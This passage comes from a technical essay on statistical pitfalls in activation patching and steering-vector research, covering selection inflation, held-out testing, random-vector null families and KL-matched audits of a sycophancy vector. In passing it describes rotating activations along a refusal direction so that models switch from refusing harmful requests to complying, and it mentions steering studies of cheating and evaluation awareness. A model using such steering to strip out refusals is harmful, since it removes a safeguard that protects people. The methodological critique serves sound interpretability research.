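The effective dimension, *d*_eff, equals *d* if all the variances are equal, and is smaller if a few dominate. The inflation, measured in standard deviations of a new pair's projection, is roughly √(*d*_eff/*n*). With 100 pairs and 100 effective dimensions, the inflation would be 1 standard deviation instead of 6.4, which is still enough to make a meaningless vector look informative.

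Probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, have even more freedom to fit noise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains a probe with 8,192 inputs on 100 examples, and notes that such a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. It therefore scores the probe only on held-out examples, and tunes it using a further split within the training set. It also reruns the whole procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. A researcher who then highlighted the best layer would have to compare it with the best layer from each shuffle, as with voxel selection.

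With steering vectors, researchers can correct this inflation without extra model runs. Before projecting a pair, they can remove its contribution from the average by using (*nv* − δ*ᵢ*)/(*n* − 1) in place of *v*. If the noise is independent, the expected projection is then exactly zero.

This inflation affects claims about how well activations separate, but it does not directly inflate steering effects. A steering experiment adds the same vector to every prompt, and the result depends on how the later layers process it. A noise vector's large projections on its own training pairs do not make the model flatter users more when it answers those questions. Reusing the pairs can thus support a false claim that the model represents flattery as a direction, without creating a false steering effect.

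A statistic computed from reused pairs can still be informative. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable where the training differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector. For pure noise, the cosine similarity between a difference and the vector is about 1/√*n*, or 0.1 with 100 pairs. This baseline is the same for all datasets of the same size, so it could not by itself produce a correlation with steering success.

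### Where circularity enters

Researchers make other choices besides picking a head, and each one can also inflate the reported effect if they make it after seeing the results.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries 33 steering settings, combining eleven groups of layers with three strengths. It keeps the setting that most changes how often a marker appears in the model's answers, as long as accuracy on a question-answering test stays within 5 points of the unsteered model's. In one direction, it measures the marker on 200 questions, where a percentage has a standard error of at most 3.5 points. If the 33 settings were independent, the best one's score would be about 2.1 standard errors too high, so selection can inflate it by at most about 7 points. The actual inflation is probably well below this because neighbouring settings behave alike.

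Tuning on fewer questions is riskier. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses five questions to choose among ten combinations of layer and coefficient, then tries finer steps around the best coefficient. These questions come from the set used to generate the pairs for the vector. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the best of ten equally good combinations would look about 14 points better than it is.

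The selection rule determines which result becomes unreliable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tries every layer and keeps the one with the most balanced effect in the positive and negative directions. Measuring the effect on the same data used to choose the layer would exaggerate how symmetrical steering is, but might not exaggerate how strong it is.

Researchers commonly test a circuit made of connections between components in one of two ways. The strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the lenient test also keeps every other outgoing connection from the same components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Trying both tests and reporting the better result could therefore inflate an effect far more than picking whichever of 144 heads scored highest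 by chance.

Patching researchers often keep only the prompts that the model gets right, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to explain. But accuracy on those prompts starts at 100%, so a patch can lower it but not raise it. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions correctly, and a patch randomly reshuffles which ones it gets right. Accuracy on the full set would stay at 60%, but accuracy on the kept prompts would fall from 100% to 60%. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same artefact in recordings of neurons. If researchers group cells by their activity before a treatment, the quiet cells will seem to fire more afterwards and the active ones less, even if the data are pure noise. A control patch on the same filtered prompts would reveal the problem by causing a similar drop.

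When a language model rates the answers, tuning a coefficient to maximise its ratings also selects for whatever that judge wrongly rewards. Testing on new prompts will not reveal this if the same judge scores them. Judges can differ a good deal. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, two judges decided whether a 2-billion-parameter model had cheated on a coding task, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This evidence is weak because the post covers only one model and was rejected by LessWrong's filter under the site's ban on AI-assisted writing. Raj kept the judge out of the tuning by choosing settings from answer probabilities and using a judge only for the final free-form answers.

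### What happens when researchers freeze their choices

Raj kept separate questions for the final test, so the experiment directly measures how much steering effects shrink on new data. It covered seven behaviours in each of the four models.

1. For each behaviour, Raj built a vector at every layer from one set of questions.
2. Raj used a validation set of 68 to 300 further questions to choose the layer. This began with a scan of all layers at coefficients of −1 and +1, followed by a search over nine neighbouring layers and eight nonzero coefficients between −2 and 2.
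3. At that layer, Raj picked the coefficient with the largest behavioural gain in each direction that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and it applied to three tests of general ability: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.
4. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new behavioural questions and new questions from the ability tests.

The behavioural gains hardly shrank. Across 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual settings changed by 0.019 on average, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The settings were not independent, because they came from 28 combinations of model and behaviour, and many shared a layer and a set of questions. Still, inflation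 of less than 1% is much smaller than in brain imaging. Neighbouring layers and coefficients probably gave similar results, so the search had fewer independent chances of producing a high score by luck than the size of the grid suggests.

The ability limits held much less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, Raj found a usable nonzero setting in only 24 of 56 cases. On the new questions, 23 of those 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 of the 24 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings (72.7%) passed both tests, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did.

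Selection explains some of these failures. A rule that takes the strongest steering within a limit favours settings close to the limit, especially those whose ability scores were high by chance. But the pass criterion was also very strict, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for a setting's change in accuracy had to be within the limit on all three tests.

Suppose steering flips 2% of a test's 1,500 questions from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, so it does no net harm. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1 point below the estimate. If the limit is a 1-point drop, this harmless setting would pass each test about half the time, and would pass all three only about one time in eight if their errors were independent. With a 3-point limit, it would nearly always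 pass.

Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence bounds may account for part of the low survival rate at 1 point, so the 37.5% is poor evidence that most of the failed settings damaged the models. It shows that 1,500 questions per test are too few to reliably certify a loss below 1 point, although a few hundred were plenty for measuring the behavioural gains.

The limits also protected only the abilities that Raj chose to measure. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. This estimate is rough, since it rests on 64 problems and the confidence interval included zero in 42 of 56 cases. But adding held-out questions from the three protected tests could not have revealed such a loss.

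### A thousand prompts from ten templates

The small inflation on 1,000 prompts depends on those prompts being independent. Many patching datasets instead fill a few templates with different names or objects, and a head may do better on one template for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. The effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the share of the variation that prompts from one template have in common. With 1,000 prompts from ten templates and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is only 48. The best of 144 useless heads would then show an effect of about 0.38 logits instead of 0.08. However many prompts the researcher adds to the same ten templates, the effective number can never exceed 50.

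Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. In their example, researchers measure ten people twice and treat the results as if they came from 20 people. A correlation then needs to reach only 0.44 to be significant, instead of the correct 0.63.

A random split does not solve the problem, because both halves contain the same templates and therefore the same quirks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often a circuit found on one version of a task fails on another, which a random split can hide. For four common tasks, including the one with the two names, they wrote variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from others. Both circuits worked on each other's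 variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. They counted a failure only if the drop in performance was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain.

One of their tasks lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. A circuit found using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The 93% came from held-out prompts, so it was not due to luck, but a researcher who had never varied the position might have reported it as a result for the whole task. The problem did not appear when the task was to complete repeated sequences, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

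Probes show a similar gap. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes on 28 datasets at a time and tests them on a 29th. It measures AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best probe scores 0.998 when the test examples come from the training datasets, and averages 0.918 when the whole dataset is new. Accuracy varies by about 0.01 between rounds with ordinary random splits, but by 0.25 to 0.30 when the whole dataset is new. A researcher using random splits would therefore report a precise result that is almost no guide to performance on the next dataset. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, probes for cheating scored 0.80 to 0.90 with random splits and close to chance on conditions absent from their training data.

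Steering can weaken in the same way. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Of 16 combinations of model, direction and topic, 14 still moved the answers the intended way, 9 of them by a statistically clear amount. Among the nine combinations with a clear effect on the original topic, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over to the other topic. On new questions from the same mix of topics, the average loss was about 1%.

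### Choosing a remedy

For most patching and steering work, the best and simplest remedy is to freeze every choice and then measure the effect once on held-out prompts. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this works even if the exploration was informal and nobody recorded every step, because the exploration did not use the held-out prompts. Splitting a fixed dataset in half leaves less data for both the search and the measurement. If a program generates the prompts, the researcher can generate new ones instead of splitting the dataset.

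Cross-fitting makes better use of scarce data, such as hand-written prompts. The researcher picks the best head on half A and measures its effect on half B, then repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two results. If the same head is best on both halves, every prompt contributes to the estimate of its effect. If the heads differ, the average measures how well the search works rather than how much any particular head matters.

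*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equally good or nearly so. When one was better by 0.8 standard deviations, a clear difference, the uncorrected estimate did best. The paper also separates the error in a winner's estimated effect from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner. If two heads matter almost equally, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, but the estimate for the chosen one can still be too high. When the only goal was to pick the better treatment, the uncorrected comparison on all the data worked best. A researcher who only wants a layer that steers well can therefore use every prompt to choose it, and needs new prompts only to report how well it works.

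Selective inference is meant to correct the estimate without new data, by calculating what scores to expect given that this head scored highest. If the second-best head scored *l*, the top score must be above *l*, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below *l*. The researcher then finds the true effects that would make the observed score unsurprising under that curve. When the top score is far above *l*, the cut-off hardly matters and the result is close to the ordinary estimate.

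The method works poorly when the best head barely beats the runner-up. Suppose the best head scores 3.0 standard errors above zero and the runner-up scores 2.9. The corrected estimate for the best head, chosen so that it is equally likely to be too high or too low, is about 3.8 standard errors below zero. The confidence interval is very wide, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals are infinitely wide on average. The method also requires an exact mathematical description of how the researcher made the choice, which rules out most exploratory work. It is most useful when researchers can't collect more data, but with language models they usually can, by running more prompts.

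Widening every interval to allow for the number of heads is easier, but the intervals can still miss the true value too often when the wrong head is selected. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with one real effect among many candidates, widened 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when noise had made the wrong candidate win.

None of these methods corrects for shared templates unless the researcher splits by template. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in a model's reasoning, keeps all versions of a base problem on the same side of each split, so that no template or near-copy appears on both. It also trains the probe on four types of error and tests it on the fifth, to check whether the probe has learned something more general than the signs of each type.

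A grouped split needs enough groups. With ten templates, holding out two leaves only two independent tests, however many prompts each contains. Accuracy varied widely between datasets in *Latent Undertow*, so a result from one or two held-out groups could be far from typical. Researchers can hold out each group in turn and report the range of results, but they then have to choose the head, layer and coefficient again each time, using only the remaining groups.

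## Which random directions should a steering vector be compared with?

Testing on held-out questions can show that a steering effect is repeatable, but not that it depends on the particular vector used. Researchers usually check for that dependence by steering with random vectors of the same length. How hard the check is to pass depends on how they draw the random vectors and how strongly they apply them. In the main audit described below, the same steering vector beat two null families and narrowly failed against a third.

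### Four null families

Researchers can draw random directions in at least four ways. In the table, *z* and *a* are lists of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and *dᵢ* is the activation difference for pair *i*. The researcher rescales each vector afterwards.

| Null family | Formula before rescaling | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $z$ | Nothing but the chosen length | All structure in the activations |
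| Principal components | $U_k a$ | The *k* directions in which activations vary most | Everything outside those directions, and any link to the behaviour |
| Covariance-matched | $\Sigma^{1/2} z$ | How much activations vary in every direction | Any link to the behaviour |
| Sign-randomised | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i$, with each $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$ | The texts, the pairing and the averaging | The consistent link between label and direction |

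Isotropic vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. In a space of *d* dimensions, their cosine similarity with any fixed direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For Qwen3-14B, an open model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.014. Isotropic vectors are therefore almost perpendicular to the steering vector, so outperforming them shows only that the steering vector has a larger effect than directions unrelated to it.

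Activations vary mainly along a few directions, so an isotropic random vector mostly pushes them in directions where they vary little. The second family avoids this by mixing only the top *k* principal components (the columns of *U_k*), which are the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. With eight components, if the steering vector lies in the space they span, its cosine with a random vector from this family has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, so some of the random vectors will resemble it.

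Multiplying *z* by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ gives a covariance-matched family, whose vectors vary in each direction as much as the activations do. This family doesn't need a cut-off at *k*. If *u* is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the cosine between *u* and these vectors has a standard deviation of roughly √(*u*ᵀΣ*u*/tr Σ), the square root of the share of all variation that lies along *u*. If that share is 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.32. The researcher has to decide which activations Σ describes. Activations from ordinary text vary by topic and style, while differences between the activations of paired texts are closer to what a steering vector is computed from.

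Sign-randomised vectors come from the label shuffling described earlier, where a coin toss for each pair decides whether to add or subtract *dᵢ*. With many pairs, they are distributed much like covariance-matched vectors, because a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. But their covariance is proportional to the average of *dᵢdᵢ*ᵀ, without first subtracting the mean difference from each *dᵢ*. The mean difference is the steering vector itself, so sign-randomised vectors vary along the direction the researcher wants to test.

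### Why equal length is not equal dose

Adding a vector can change both the direction and the length of an activation. If a vector of length 5 is added to a perpendicular activation of length 10, the activation turns by 27 degrees and its length grows to 11.2. If the two are parallel, the activation does not turn and its length grows to 15. Isotropic random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular to the activation, but a steering vector may not be.

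*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated changes in angle from changes in length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers could recognise concepts such as positive sentiment almost as well after the researchers rescaled every activation to the same length, but did little better than chance when given only the length. Length still affected fluency. Under strong steering, making the activations 20% longer lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering effect little.

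A more serious problem is that later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Two vectors of equal length can therefore disturb the output by very different amounts, even on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Off-target KL measures the disturbance on those prompts as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering.

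For small interventions, we can work out how it depends on direction. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of token *y* before steering and *p_c*(*y*) its probability after adding *cv* to the activation *h*. Let *g_y* and *H_y* be the first and second derivatives of log *p*(*y*) with respect to *h*. Then

$$\log p_c(y) \approx \log p(y) + c\,g_y^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top H_y v$$

The divergence is the average of log *p*(*y*) − log *p_c*(*y*) over tokens, weighted by *p*(*y*). The first-order term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The average of *H_y* is −*F*, where *F* is the average of *g_yg_y*ᵀ and is known as the Fisher information. This leaves

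$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where κ is the off-target KL and *F* is now averaged over the unrelated prompts. If *v*ᵀ*Fv* is 100 times larger for the steering vector than for a random one, the random vector needs a coefficient ten times larger to disturb the output equally.

If *s* is the behaviour score and ∇*s* is the direction in which it rises fastest, the change in score at a fixed κ is

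$$\Delta s \approx c\,v^\top\nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Matching random directions to the steering vector by KL lets us compare how much each direction changes the behaviour for the same amount of general disturbance. If we match them by length instead, *v*ᵀ*Fv* can still vary, and the steering vector could change the behaviour more than the random directions do simply because the model is more sensitive to it overall.

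In practice, researchers find each coefficient by trial and error, so the match doesn't rely on the approximation. But it depends on which unrelated prompts they use and how many tokens they include, so vectors matched on one set of prompts may disturb another set by different amounts.

### An audit with matched KL

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, used KL matching to test a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They fixed the tests and thresholds before seeing the results.

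1. They built the vector at layer 28 and drew 320 vectors from each of three families: isotropic, the top eight principal components, and sign-randomised. They did not include a covariance-matched family.
2. For each vector, including the real one, they searched for a coefficient that gave an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. The search never used behaviour scores.
3. They steered the model on 128 two-option questions and measured the change in the logit difference between the answers.
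4. To pass, the real vector had to beat every family at a Holm-corrected threshold of 0.01. It had to do so both on its average effect and on its seventh-smallest effect among the 128 questions, which shows how steering works on the questions where it works worst.

The real vector moved the average logit difference by 4.23 in the intended direction.

| Null family | 95th percentile of null effects | Draws that beat 4.23 | Holm-corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
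|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The formula given earlier gives p = 1/321 for each of the two families with no draw above the real effect, and correcting for three families raises this to 3/321, or 0.0093. The sign-randomised family had four draws above the real effect, so its p-value is 5/321, or 0.0156. Holm's method leaves this value unchanged because it is the largest of the three. The average effect therefore passed against two families and failed against the sign-randomised one. The failure was narrow, since the effect would have passed with two draws above 4.23 instead of four, or at the usual threshold of 0.05.

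The vector did much worse on the lower tail. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering moved the model the wrong way by at least 1.5 logits on at least seven questions. The result was far from significant against any family, with corrected p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. Luo and colleagues never measured how often their tail test would detect a vector that worked, so they treat this as a failure to establish the claim rather than evidence against it.

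Isotropic vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect, although they were nearly perpendicular to the real vector. Chance alignment with the real vector cannot explain this average, because *v* and −*v* are equally likely and any effect that reverses with the vector cancels out. The increase must come from disturbance that changes the score in the same direction for both *v* and −*v*. Disturbing the model may weaken whatever preference it started with, as in the patching example where damage alone scored 0.5.

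However, it would be wrong to subtract this 26.5% from the real effect, because most of that effect depended on the vector's sign. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, almost equal and opposite to the original +4.23, and the average of the two, the part that does not depend on sign, is only 0.17. This is evidence for specificity that the comparison of sizes does not capture.

### Why shuffled vectors resemble the real one

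Luo and colleagues later reconstructed all 960 null vectors from the saved random seed and measured each one's cosine similarity with the real vector. The cosines of the sign-randomised vectors were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, as they would be for random directions in a space of only three dimensions. The four that beat the real vector were close to being copies of it, with cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93.

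This happens because random signs rarely split evenly. With 100 pairs, one sign will typically outnumber the other by about 10, so the shuffled average keeps about a tenth of whatever all the pairs share. The averaging also shrinks what the pairs don't share to about a tenth of its usual size in a single pair. Rescaling the vector then enlarges both parts by the same factor.

We can calculate the overlap exactly enough to predict it. Let *u* be the real vector scaled to length 1, and let *pᵢ* = *dᵢ*ᵀ*u* be the part of each difference that lies along it. The shuffled vector's component along *u* is the average of *εᵢpᵢ*. The signs are independent, so this has a standard deviation of rms(*p*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square. For the same reason, the cross terms in the shuffled vector's squared length average to zero, and its length is about rms(‖*d*‖)/√*n*. Dividing the first by the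 second gives the standard deviation of the cosine:

$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\text{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

The two factors of √*n* cancel, so adding pairs does not automatically reduce the overlap. *A* is the share of a typical pair difference that lies along the real vector. In the audit, *A* was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577.

Luo and colleagues also calculated *A* for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using two related Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with *A* was 0.979. The approximation was off by 0.075 on average, and it becomes less accurate when the pair differences vary greatly in length. Researchers can calculate both *A* and the cosines from the stored activations, without running the model again.

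If all the differences have the same length, *A* is the root mean square of their cosines with the steering vector. Braun found that steering is more reliable where these cosines are high, probably because CAA adds the same vector to every prompt. Shuffled vectors should therefore resemble the real vector most where steering works best.

The overlap matters because even partly aligned vectors had large effects. Across all three families pooled, vectors with a cosine around 0.30 produced 73% of the real effect, and those around 0.49 produced 85%. At a cosine of −0.88, the effect was −80% of the real one. Within the sign-randomised family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. Luo and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers a single behaviour, layer and model. The families also differ in more than alignment, so the pooled figures don't isolate the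 effect of alignment.

KL matching may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a vector is 0.3 parts real steering vector and 0.95 parts a direction that has no effect on the model. At equal length, it would have about 30% of the real vector's effect. To reach the same KL, it would need a coefficient 3.3 times as large, which would restore the full effect. Matching by KL therefore gives vectors that partly overlap the real one much larger effects than matching by length does.

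### Does the overlap invalidate the test?

The p-value from a sign-randomised test is valid even when the randomised vectors overlap with the real one, as long as the orientation of each pair is exchangeable. This means that under the null hypothesis, the data would have been equally likely with the pair's two labels swapped. The real vector is then one more draw from the same distribution as the randomised vectors.

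The overlap reduces the test's power. In the extreme case where every pair differs in exactly the same way, *A* is 1 and every shuffled vector is, after rescaling, either the real vector or its reverse. About half of the null draws would tie with the real vector, so p would be about 0.5 however well it steered. Failing the test would then be almost no evidence about whether the effect depends on the direction. The audit was far less extreme, since the real vector beat 316 of 320 shuffled vectors, but narrowly failing the test is still only weak evidence against specificity.

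Another experiment in the audit supports this reading. Luo and colleagues built artificial vectors with a known cosine to ∇*s*, the direction that raises the score fastest, and checked whether they beat the 95th percentile of all three families. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 did, but those with 0.15 did not. The real CAA vector had a cosine of 0.154, near the limit of what the combined comparison could detect. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to exceed the highest null effect when the comparison used only isotropic vectors.

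No degree of overlap can confirm exchangeability, which is a separate assumption. In the pairs behind the audited vector, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so these pairs cannot be used to check whether the opening word affected the result. In a follow-up with new data, 19 of 30 checks found that the activations differed systematically with the truth of a claim or the prompt template. Excluding shuffled vectors with badly unbalanced signs did not change any decision in the follow-up, but that does not show that exchangeability holds.

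### Can any vector pass?

Failing the tests is informative only if some vector can pass them all, so Luo and colleagues ran positive controls, cases where they expected a real effect. One vector made the model continue English text in French. Another, for detoxifying text, was a harder case that they expected to score lower. They tested both in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 questions and 999 draws per family. The lower-tail test used the 26th-smallest effect.

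| Model | Behaviour | Average effect | Lower-tail effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.29 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.61 | Pass |

Three of the four passed every test, including the lower-tail test. So a steering vector can meet the standard that the sycophancy vector didn't meet, at least with more questions and draws.

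The sycophancy audit shuffled differently, though, by tossing a coin for each pair. Here, the researchers gave a plus sign to exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 and a minus sign to the other eight. This balance cancels whatever all the pairs share, which removes the main source of resemblance to the real vector. These passes therefore don't show that the vectors would have beaten independently shuffled ones. Balanced signs also weaken the guarantee behind the p-value, which treats the real labelling as one more draw from the same pool. That no longer holds exactly, because the real labelling has all plus signs and could never occur as a balanced draw.

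The three passes also depend on the p-values' assumption that both orientations of a pair are equally likely. A sensitivity analysis relaxes this assumption by letting the odds of one orientation rise to a limit, Γ. Under the usual definition, Γ = 1.10 allows a probability of up to 52.4% instead of 50%. None of the three still passed in the worst case at this limit, so even a slight imbalance across many pairs could, in principle, have produced them. Luo and colleagues describe the calculation as conservative, so it does not show that the passes were false positives.

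### Controls at 109 steering settings

Raj tested many more steering vectors but drew far fewer random vectors for each. For each of the 109 settings described earlier, Raj drew 20 isotropic vectors of the same length as the real vector, 20 isotropic vectors matched to it by off-target KL, and 20 label-shuffled vectors rescaled to its length. Raj matched KL on prompts from the six behaviours that the vector did not target, and accepted a match within 10%. This was possible for 94.7% of the random vectors overall but only 82% in Mistral 7B.

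The null effects averaged close to zero, while the real vectors' effects averaged 0.124. The families of null directions differed much more in how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null effects than in their average effect.

| Null family | Average null effect | Settings where the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile | Lowest share in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
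| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96.3%) | 90.6% (Llama 3.1) |
| Matched off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84.4%) | 80.0% (Mistral) |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72.5%) | 53.1% (Llama 3.1) |

The gap in averages is almost uninformative because these families are symmetric. If a shuffled vector raises the score by 0.12, its reverse is equally likely and should lower the score by about as much, so the average is near zero even if many individual vectors have large effects. A vector with an effect of 0.124 would exceed that average by about 0.124 whether its effect was the largest in the family or merely above the median. The share of settings in which the real vector beats the tail of the null distribution is more informative, because it reflects how many null vectors do as well as the real one.

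Raj's averages also hide any general effect of disturbing the model. The 109 settings include attempts to raise and to lower each behaviour, and Raj counted a change in the intended direction as positive. If random disturbance always raised a score by 0.05, it would count as +0.05 when the aim was to raise the behaviour and −0.05 when the aim was to lower it. So an average near zero is compatible with the sizeable general effect that Luo and colleagues measured.

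The real vectors beat the tail less often as the comparison became stricter. When random vectors were matched on KL instead of length, the share of settings in which the real vectors beat the tail fell by 12 percentage points, as we would expect if many equal-length random vectors had disturbed the output too little for a fair comparison. Shuffling lowered the share further, and in Llama 3.1 the real vectors beat the tail in only 17 of 32 settings. An overlap in direction between the shuffled and real vectors, like the one in Qwen3-14B, could explain that low count, but the results do not show whether Llama 3.1 had one.

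Twenty draws are too few to locate a 97.5th percentile precisely. With the usual interpolation, it falls about halfway between the largest and second-largest of the 20 null effects. A useless vector would exceed that point between 5% and 7% of the time, not 2.5%. If every vector were useless, we would expect about five to eight of the 109 settings to pass by chance, but 79 passed even the strictest comparison. The settings were not independent, but this is still good evidence that many of the vectors had effects that depended on their direction, although we can't tell which ones from these counts.

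The small number of draws also helps reconcile the two studies. In Qwen3-14B, 4 of 320 shuffled vectors (1.25%) outperformed the sycophancy vector. With only 20 draws from the same family, the chance that none would outperform it is 0.9875²⁰, or 78%. The sycophancy vector failed one study's strict test but would therefore usually have passed the other study's looser one.

### Do random directions do anything?

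Some researchers regard a random direction as a placebo that doesn't change the model's behaviour, and early work suggested this. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, the forerunner of CAA, in 2023 and observed that random vectors of the same length as the steering vector usually left the model's text unchanged or only reworded it. One proposed explanation is that deep networks are robust to random noise, so a vector has little effect unless it points in a direction the network uses.

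*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found a similar result when it steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards using analogies. The learned vector raised the overall score to 3.94 at a coefficient of 1, while random vectors of equal length left it at about 3.22 at every coefficient from 0 to 2.

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating them in a plane that contained the refusal direction switched models between refusing harmful requests and complying with them. Rotating them in a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, refusals changed erratically with the angle, and the outputs were often incoherent or irrelevant.

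This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating by the same angle doesn't give the same dose in every plane either. Rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane, and very little of it lies in a random plane. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, that part is about √(2/3584), or 2.4%, of the activation's length, so even a half turn moves the activation by less than 5% of its length. Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations throughout the network, so small changes could add up, but the dose was probably still much smaller than in the refusal plane.

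Their measure of refusal was also insensitive to small changes. It counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" in answers to 104 harmful requests, and the unsteered models already used such phrases in 79% to 100% of their answers. A random rotation could not raise that rate much further, and one that slightly weakened the tendency to refuse might not change the opening words.

When Vu and Nguyen combined the refusal direction with one random direction, most models became harder to control, but Qwen2.5-7B still responded reliably. Llama-3.2-3B also responded clearly, though at different angles. As in the sycophancy audit, a partly random intervention could keep much of the effect.

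Random directions can also change what a model writes without making the text incoherent. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a direction meant to adjust the share of "social" events, which change relationships between characters. The control was a single random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the real one, and each condition had 100 stories. At the two highest of six strengths, the random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, and neither 95% confidence interval included zero. In an earlier trial with 30 stories per condition, none of the randomly steered stories had degenerated.

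The real vector had much larger effects. At the highest strength, it changed the share by +26.1 points in one direction and −32.7 in the other, relative to no steering. Relative to the random vector, the changes were +33.9 and −24.9. Which direction seemed to work better therefore depended on the baseline, although both effects were clear with either one.

One random vector cannot show what random vectors do in general. Jung and colleagues did not test the reverse of their random vector, so the drop it caused could come from general disturbance or from something specific to that vector. The 320 isotropic vectors in the sycophancy audit are better evidence, and one in twenty of them had more than half the real vector's effect. The audit used coefficients large enough for its random vectors to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector did, and it measured a logit difference, which registers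 small changes. Most reports that random directions have no effect come from experiments that matched length or angle and scored whole answers. In such experiments, a random direction can seem to have no effect because the disturbance was too small or the measure too coarse.

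## Does beating a random direction show that the vector carries the named concept?

A steering vector contains whatever consistently differs between the positive and negative examples, whether or not the researcher meant to vary it. Suppose that in a set of sycophancy pairs, every positive answer flatters the user and also begins with "Yes", while every negative answer begins with "No". The activation difference for pair *i* is then

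$$d_i = s + c + e_i$$

where *s* comes from the flattery, *c* from the opening word, and *eᵢ* from everything that varies between pairs. Averaging over many pairs shrinks *eᵢ* but leaves *s* + *c*.

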